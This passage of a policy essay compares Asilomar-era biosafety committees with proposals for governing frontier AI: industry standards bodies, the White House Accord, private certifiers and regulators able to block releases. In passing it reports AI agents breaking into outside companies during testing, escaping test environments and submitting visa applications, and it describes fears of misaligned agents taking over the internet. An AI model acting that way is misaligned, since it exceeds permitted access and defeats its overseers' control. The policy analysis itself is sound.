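A constructed calculation shows how little the record reveals. Suppose that an observer in 1976 sees a 10% chance that the research is truly dangerous and, separately, a 50% chance that the committees are effective. If the research is harmless, no disaster will happen whatever the committees do. If it is dangerous, the chance of avoiding a disaster is 90% with effective committees and 30% with ineffective ones. The overall chance of no disaster is then:

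0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.96

After decades without a disaster, the observer should raise the probability that the committees were effective from 50% to only about 52% (0.495 ÷ 0.96), and lower the probability that the research was dangerous from 10% to about 6% (0.06 ÷ 0.96). With these numbers, the record is stronger evidence that the hazard was small than that the committees worked.

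The 1981 exemption for E. coli K-12 supports the same conclusion. If the special precautions had been containing a serious danger, removing them should have exposed it, but no disaster followed.

Grace also concludes that the precautions would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than biologists believed at the time. The value of the other precautions depends on what might escape. Suppose a dangerous organism gets out of a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. They would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but would delay the escape of one that destroys civilisation by only about a month. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the study, cautioned that nobody had separately vetted Grace's basic conclusions, but the argument about escapes does not depend on disputed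 history.

The defenders can reasonably reply that their case does not depend on the committees having prevented a disaster. Nobody could be sure in 1975 that the hazard was small, and Grace found that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better. It can be sensible to guard against a catastrophe that is unlikely to happen. On this view, the committees should be judged by how they dealt with their ignorance. They started with strict rules and relaxed them as evidence came in, although the first revision took far too long. The effort also improved laboratory precautions, which both Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church count among Asilomar's most important results.

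This is a reasonable defence of the committees' judgement, but it doesn't show what they would have done about a serious danger. Grace thinks the scientists could have moved many experiments to a higher containment level or added them to the forbidden list. It is less clear that they would have shut down a large part of their field because of a suspicion. They wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation, and a significant minority believed that nobody should ever constrain science.

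Baltimore was cautious about a similar inference in a later controversy. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to make heritable changes in people until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. Baltimore, who chaired the 2018 summit, called this "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge write that they know of no further attempts but are "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint". They recommend that scientific leaders propose guiding principles for the use of AI in research, and they accept that stricter governance may be necessary.

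### A constructed example of AI review

None of the AI bodies and proposals described below copies the RAC's whole system of local review, national advice and final decisions by a government agency. The following hypothetical example shows how such a system might handle a large training run.

A company plans to train a model with five times the computing power of its last one. Before starting, the team files a plan with the company's safety committee. The plan covers how much computing power and what data the team will use, what abilities it expects the model to have, and how the previous model did in tests for dangerous abilities. As precautions, the team specifies who can copy the model, whether the model can reach the internet, and when training will stop for testing. Like a biologist filling in the NIH's memorandum, the team proposes a containment level and explains how it will meet that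 level.

The company committee has five members of staff from outside the team and two people with no ties to the company. It can approve the plan, demand stronger precautions or refuse. If it approves, the plan must still go to the national committee when any of these triggers applies:

- The run will use more than twice the computing power of any run the national committee has reviewed.
- The previous model came close to a danger threshold, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon.
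- The company wants to let the model do AI research with little human supervision.
- The company wants to drop a precaution that it used for the previous model.

The first trigger applies here. So does the last, because the company wants to give the model internet access during training, which it did not allow before.

The national committee has fifteen scientists, from fields including machine learning, computer security and biology, and five other members. Anyone who works for the company or a competitor leaves the room. The committee has 30 days to advise a government agency, which can approve the run, refuse all or part of it, or attach conditions. The committee recommends that the agency approve the training but refuse the internet access. It also wants the company to pause halfway and submit new test results. If those results show a dangerous ability, the agency can forbid the second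 half.

The committee can change the triggers as it learns. After several uneventful runs of this size, it might advise the agency to leave similar ones to the company committees, as the NIH did with most K-12 work. If the tests go badly, it might ask to review smaller runs too.

Some parts of the RAC's system would be hard to reproduce. A biologist could describe an experiment in fairly full detail beforehand, but a training run may produce abilities that its designers did not expect, which is why the example needs a second review halfway through. Many of the people who best understand such runs work for the companies competing to build the models, so a rule that makes them leave the room would also remove much of the expertise. The agency would also need something it could withhold from a company that ignored it, as the NIH could withhold grants.

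### Partial versions for AI

Some AI companies have already borrowed the idea of containment levels. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Models with more dangerous abilities require stricter security and tighter limits on their use. In May 2025 the company applied the third level's protections to its Claude Opus 4 model before establishing that the model needed them, much as the NIH had set strict containment before it had good evidence of danger. But Anthropic wrote the levels and decided which one applied, without needing the agreement of any outside committee.

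In 2024, a group linked to the US National Academy of Sciences proposed a national body, the Strategic Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Science, to monitor how researchers use AI and give them regularly updated guidance. The council would have no power over companies that build frontier models. *Biographies of Framework Authors, Paper Authors, and Editors*, an appendix to a book edited by Jamieson, Mazza and Kearney, lists the 24 people behind the proposal. They include Marcia McNutt, then the Academy's president, as well as professors of law, ethics and physics and three people employed by Google or Microsoft.

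In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) also wants to help scientists agree on what they know, and proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, lead the effort. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so Bommasani thinks the conference could represent AI researchers in a way that summits of politicians and executives cannot.

Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau picks authors with a range of specialities and nationalities. The authors work towards agreement through repeated discussion rather than voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and can record dissent. NeurIPS would only advise governments. It also depends heavily on money from AI companies,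 whose employees attend in large numbers. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage these ties much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, also along the lines of the IPCC, to establish a scientific position on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warned that the commission would have little research to draw on and would have to resist political pressure. They proposed a separate organisation, comparable to the international agencies for civil aviation and atomic energy, to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. The RAC, by contrast, both assessed the science and drafted the rules.

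The United Nations has since created an advisory body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence in an annual report. The panel may not tell governments what to do. Bommasani notes that it also took inspiration from the IPCC, but thought in 2025 that its exact function was unclear and that President Trump's remarks at the UN might have jeopardised its role.

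The European Union's scientific panel has more influence. Under the EU's AI Act, it can have up to 60 experts, all independent of AI developers. They advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and can send it a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel cannot restrict a model, but its alert can lead the Commission to investigate. Like the RAC, the panel advises an agency that has real powers, but the RAC's scientists came from the field they oversaw, while the EU keeps developers' employees off its panel.

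### Asilomar after 1975

The conference grounds have also become a favourite place to discuss the dangers of new technology. In January 2017, AI researchers and other specialists met there for a conference on beneficial AI organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to human survival, described it as a sequel to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. The 2017 conference produced a list of principles but no committee to apply them.

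The anniversary meeting of February 2025 was mainly about biotechnology, with AI as one of five themes. According to Cobb, who was there, 300 people came from six continents. The organisers deliberately invited younger researchers, social scientists, activists and people from China and the Global South, and they did not try to reach a single conclusion. They published 27 "entreaties" drafted by participants, each endorsed by at least 10% of the attendees, or about 30 people. Cobb contrasts this with 1975, when the participants had one limited aim and could settle it by a vote. The wider group in 2025 raised more of the questions people cared about, but it was much less able to produce rules an agency could adopt.

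One entreaty suggests "data access levels" for AI models used in biology. According to Rice University, these would sort models by risk, an approach borrowed from biosafety levels, and the drafters thought they would also need other safeguards, such as checks on users. An example from the meeting shows why withholding data is not enough by itself. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses known to cause disease in humans from its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put the missing data back and shared the result online.

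In April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts from universities, research institutes, national laboratories, governments and the AI industry to Asilomar to discuss AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons. The meeting launched an "Asilomar Process" to develop practical safeguards. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first seven principles from this process. One is that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Another is that AI developers should assess new abilities before releasing a model and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. The conference secretariat adopted the principles after the discussions, whereas participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference voted on its recommendations.

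Herzog and colleagues also want a standing forum in which AI developers and outside security experts decide together which new abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Of these ideas, this is the closest to the RAC, because a permanent group with technical knowledge would consider particular dangers as they appeared. It would also correct one of the RAC's early weaknesses by including experts on the harm as well as the technology. But the Asilomar principles are only guidance, with no way to make a company accept the forum's decisions.

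## The case for an industry-run standards body

Several leaders of AI companies want a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI. Such a body is run or funded by an industry and writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under government supervision. American stockbrokers already have one. They fund it and hold seats on its board, but the law requires them to join, and the body can fine them or bar them from the business. Supporters think an AI version could hire people who understand the models and revise its tests as fast as the technology changes, while a public agency oversees it.

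### How FINRA works

The brokers' body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It makes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes.

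FINRA's power comes from compulsory membership. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokers. A firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The RAC never had comparable power over private companies.

FINRA writes its own rules, but most of them need approval before they take effect. It files each proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the financial markets. The SEC publishes the proposal, invites comments, and approves or rejects it. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules without a proposal from FINRA.

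FINRA examiners inspect member firms, more often where they see more risk, and can demand documents and testimony. If they find violations, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, or bar individuals from working for any member. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In November 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the case, because the Constitution probably does not let a private body use that power without government review. An AI standards body that wanted to keep a company out of the market would presumably face the same limit.

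FINRA's board has more governors representing the public than industry, while the RAC always had a majority of scientists. Even a public majority may not be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, two of whose three authors had been senior AI officials in the US government, warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest that pull the board away from the public's priorities.

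Neither FINRA nor the SEC caught Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous fraud out of a FINRA member firm for years. FINRA pointed out that the fraud was in the firm's investment advice business, which it had no authority to inspect. An AI body could have a similar blind spot if it tested the models that companies release but not the ones they use internally.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. It proposes a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. Hassabis expects AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain within "a few short years".

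Companies would submit their frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. Fortune (2026) reports that the leading AI companies would pay, and that the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source AI community. The body would also develop the benchmarks used to decide which models count as "frontier", and therefore which companies must submit them.

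Hassabis wants most of the money to come from industry because the body would need to hire world-class technical staff and buy large amounts of computing power. Governments could pay for both, but they would have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

The plan goes beyond FINRA in one respect. Besides writing rules and reviewing particular models, the body would be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). FINRA offers little guidance on how to manage a slowdown, since nobody expects it to limit how fast the brokerage business grows.

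Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported praise for the proposal from rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". But Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, and Altman had proposed a US-led international forum to certify countries as well as companies.

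Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was also reviewing a proposal for a body modelled on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing the proposal, under which the SEC would supervise the new body. According to Fortune, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That authority was designed for the securities industry, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before anyone could require AI companies to join.

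Testing before release would also come too late for some of the dangers that prompted the proposal. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into outside companies during testing. A body that first saw a model 30 days before release could not have prevented those break-ins unless it also set rules for how companies test and use models internally.

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported no consensus on how to proceed. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) had reported that Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of the year. The current US arrangement is looser. Each company hires its own auditor, and the commitments the White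 House published on 3 December do not include a joint testing body.

### Private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposes several private certifiers rather than one. Government would authorise and oversee them, and AI companies would choose whether to use them. A certifier would check that a company met "a heightened standard of care". In return, the law would protect the company from tort suits (civil claims for harm) over what customers do with its models.

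If a criminal used a certified company's model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal, but they could not sue the company for failing to prevent the misuse. They could still sue the company under consumer protection or civil rights law, since Ball's proposal covers only torts. A company without a certificate would face the same tort claims as it does today.

Ball proposes certifying companies rather than individual models, partly because developers now update models almost weekly and a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. A certifier could then examine a company's security, its research practices and the models it uses internally. This would cover much of what a pre-release test leaves out. A certifier could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

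The main incentive, protection from lawsuits, may be weak, though. It is worth a lot to a company that expects to lose in court, but much less to one that thinks courts will rarely blame a developer for what its customers do. It would also deprive victims of a possible route to compensation. Competition between certifiers is another risk, because a company could choose the most lenient one. Ball wants certifiers to compete on cost and methods, and proposes safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to win clients. Much would depend on whether the government was willing to withdraw a lenient certifier's authorisation, which would make its certificates worthless to clients.

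### What the companies have done together

The leading companies already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 26 July 2023. Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* lists its aims as advancing safety research, identifying good practice, and sharing knowledge with policymakers and academics. Members had to develop and deploy frontier models, as the Forum defined them, and show a strong commitment to safety. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, said the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby".

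The Forum has been useful when its members had a common opponent. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through it to detect Chinese competitors extracting results from their models to catch up. This shows that fierce rivals can exchange sensitive information through a body they run. But each company loses money when someone copies its model, so this doesn't show whether the Forum could hold a member to a safety rule that would cause it to lose its lead.

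The companies have also made voluntary promises before. In July 2023 they agreed to have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any yet released. The companies meant to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. Three years later, a different president asked for another set of voluntary promises.

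### The White House Accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The accord is also called the joint commitment because the signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

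Each company promised four layers of control. On 3 December, after a meeting with officials, the companies added deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives these in full. The table combines both sets of promises.

| Layer | Promise of 29 September | Deadline agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use; keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
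| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors; make sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The third layer allows different kinds of auditor, such as one who visits occasionally or an embedded evaluator with continuing access much like an employee's.

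The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practice. This part of the accord comes closest to a standards body, but the companies would be writing the standards they have to follow, without the outside board members that Hassabis proposed.

### The Super Intelligence Force

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, deals with the companies. Trump named its four leaders on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He headed the SEC, which supervises FINRA, during Trump's first term, so he knows the FINRA model as a supervisor. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump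 names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) says the Force will also reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

According to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the Force took its first "action" after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. On 15 October, the Force adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, ending in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models.

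When Trump named its leaders, the Force had no budget and no legal authority. It can call the companies to a meeting and ask them for dates, as it did in December, but it has nothing like the SEC's power over FINRA.

### What the government can enforce

The accord has no penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Its deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but no date is set for the auditor to finish. Each company sets its own minimum standards. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by the end of January, according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

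Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring failed to notice a model entering outside computer systems. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the fault. If the company does nothing because the repair would delay a product, the auditor can complain again or resign. None of the accord's four layers requires anyone to tell the government or the public. A body with FINRA's powers could fine or suspend the company, which would have to appeal to the supervising agency to contest the penalty.

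The government still has powers that do not depend on the accord. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public statement about a safety audit might count as deception. Ferguson has already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments. The investigation is awkward for Ferguson, since the Force is supposed to coordinate with the same companies, but it gives the companies a stronger reason to cooperate than the accord does.

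Reactions to the accord differed mainly on what should come next. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility and treated the work as finished. Under the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the move towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

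### The capture objection

Critics of an industry-run body think it would be captured from the start, meaning that it would serve the companies it oversees. Two days before OpenAI confirmed its plan, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting those companies decide who writes them and whose interests they protect.

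Rules can shut out rivals even if nobody intends it. Suppose a company has to spend $30 million on staff, testing and legal work to get a model through review. That would be 0.1% of yearly revenue for a company that makes $30 billion, but 20% for a start-up that makes $150 million. Axios makes a similar point, that large companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated process.

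A rule's content can affect competition as much as its cost. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that a governance system might encourage, but notes that developers of open-weight models often cannot do it, because other people run those models on their own computers. Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. If a standards body made monitoring compulsory, a company that keeps its models on its own servers could comply easily, but an open-weight developer might have to leave the market. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but the companies voting for it would also profit from it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety or profit had decided the vote.

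Defenders reply that a government supervisor would have to approve the rules. The SEC's power over FINRA is a real check, because FINRA usually cannot change its rules in its members' favour without a public filing and the SEC's consent. But the industry can influence the supervisor too. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The gift does not prove that anyone softened the accord in return, but it makes supervision by the White House less reassuring than supervision by an agency with its own legal duties.

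Outside board members are another safeguard, and FINRA gives them a majority. Hassabis's plan includes independent experts and open-source representatives but does not guarantee them a majority. If companies hold most of the votes, the outsiders can explain their objections in public but cannot stop a rule that protects the largest developers. Even with a majority, the outsiders would rely on the companies for much of their information.

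The strongest argument for industry money and staff is technical knowledge. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, few people can test frontier models properly, and more and more of them work for private companies. Outside evaluators also depend on the companies for access. Companies can refuse it, and they now usually grant it for one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement. A body with compulsory membership could require every company to provide access, which would be a large improvement.

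A standards body can use AI companies' knowledge without letting them pay for every part of its work. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends separating three jobs from the start. People funded only from outside the industry would define "safe" and "tested." The companies would fund shared testing equipment, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons. The evaluations would be separate from both.

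The credit-rating comparison is a stronger objection to the accord than to a body like FINRA. Brokers must pay FINRA and cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. Under the accord, a company chooses its own auditor and can presumably choose a different one the next year. Ball's certifiers would have the same weakness if the government did not supervise them closely.

Close supervision would also require expertise within the government. The SEC can judge a proposed rule for brokers because its staff know the securities business. An agency supervising AI standards would have to hire AI specialists to judge a proposed test of whether a model deceives its users, and it would recruit them from the same small group as the standards body and the companies.

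## The case for a government regulator that can block a release

If an industry-run body needs a capable government agency to supervise it, Congress could instead give that agency the power to test models and block their release. The best-known advocate of this approach is Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He wrote in November 2026 that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He argues that one unsafe company can endanger the public even if all the others behave safely.

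### The aviation model

An American aircraft maker cannot sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The agency must also approve test flights, and it can ground a type of aircraft already in service. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed regulating frontier models in much the same way. Anthropic had previously supported laws that only required developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei thought that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a stricter law might have missed them. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability has since shown that the risks are real.

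Under this plan, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside testing. Quartz (2026) put Anthropic's threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The testers would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. A government agency, or private organisations that it authorised and inspected, could do the testing. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

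The private testers would resemble Dean Ball's certifiers, except that companies could not opt out and would get no protection from lawsuits in return. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation.

Aviation also shows that legal power to block a product is of little use if the regulator depends on the manufacturer to find faults. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before the agency grounded the aircraft in March 2019.

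### From testing to pacing

Amodei's June plan had the same gap as Hassabis's, since tests before release could not have prevented OpenAI's break-ins that July. That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the break-ins had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

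He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would host embedded evaluators, who could examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

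In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release.
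3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle makes the plan more like aviation rules, under which the regulator also controls test flights. The last two would give the government power over the pace of the whole field, a power the RAC never had.

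One way to limit the speed of AI development is to make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. If a company produced a new frontier model every 70 days, that wait would lengthen the cycle by at most a fifth, and by less if researchers kept working with the older model in the meantime. A law would need to require a much longer wait to slow the field substantially, and someone would have to decide which models were capable enough to trigger it.

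In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported an unfavorable reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who supports stronger regulation, agrees with Amodei on liability and on letting states pass stricter laws, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared eight days before Amodei's June essay. OpenAI agrees that elected governments should set the rules, but its plan would not give the government power to block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models, would evaluate the most capable ones before public release. This requirement would begin once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend precautions, but the company would decide whether to release the model,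 and would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model without penalty.

This deadline would stop an understaffed agency from holding up the industry. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint, notes that it would also make the safeguard weakest when the agency was busiest. Suppose CAISI can finish three evaluations in the time allowed, and companies submit five models at once. Two models, possibly the two most dangerous, could then go on sale without a completed evaluation.

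OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could do this quickly, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests. In the meantime the country could have neither working state laws nor a working federal system.

The blueprint partly covers internal use. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine a company's security, its most capable internal models and its progress towards recursive self-improvement. They would report their findings to CAISI, which would use them to advise policymakers.

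### The framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has a more detailed plan for enforcement. It would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold, and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five areas: biological, nuclear and other weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks.

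Government examiners would check whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private verifiers could help with the first check if a healthy market for them developed, but the government would always do the second itself. Companies would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one company. If private verifiers eventually did most of the checking, the company would choose one for each risk area and the government would assign another. This addresses a weakness of the White House Accord, under which each company hires its own auditor.

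Frameworks would list the conditions under which a company must stop. For unforeseen dangers, named senior officials could order a halt to development, internal use or release, or recall a model already in service. An order issued at noon on a Friday would lapse at noon on Monday unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If the government had asked, the order would stay in force while the court considered it, but would lapse if the court took too long. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent.

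Under ARI, the regulator could not lower the level of safety from one round of standards to the next, and only Congress could remove a risk area. The NIH, by contrast, relaxed its recombinant DNA rules as the danger came to look smaller. An ARI regulator would have less freedom to respond if it found that a risk was imaginary, though it could simplify technical requirements without reducing safety. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

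Congress has begun work on its own version, *The Frontier Act* (2026). Under the U.S. House text, licensed verifiers would assess how very large developers manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

### Altman's international forum

A national regulator cannot stop a company abroad from training a dangerous model. To address this, Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would agree on standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make AI technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. A country that broke the rules could therefore lose access. Altman's precedents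 include international aviation rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which operated through most of the Cold War.

A country that wanted American models would have reason to join, but a country that could build its own would have much less reason. The forum would also have trouble checking compliance. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, but they would learn little about a training run by looking at a data centre from outside.

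Altman had already raised the idea at a G7 summit in France in June. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane as saying that countries and businesses were coalescing around it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* urged the leaders to accept if governments and civil society helped set the standards and the standards were enforceable. In September, OpenAI renewed its call for a US-led coalition, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). Altman and Amodei argued for global cooperation at the United Nations that week, but Trump rejected a global approach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). His administration has taken a more modest step with China, a hotline for reporting AI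 incidents, which Amodei mentions in his November essay.

### Powers the European Union already has

The EU has come closest to giving a regulator these powers in law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

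Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The maximum fine for a company with yearly revenue of $30 billion would be $900 million.

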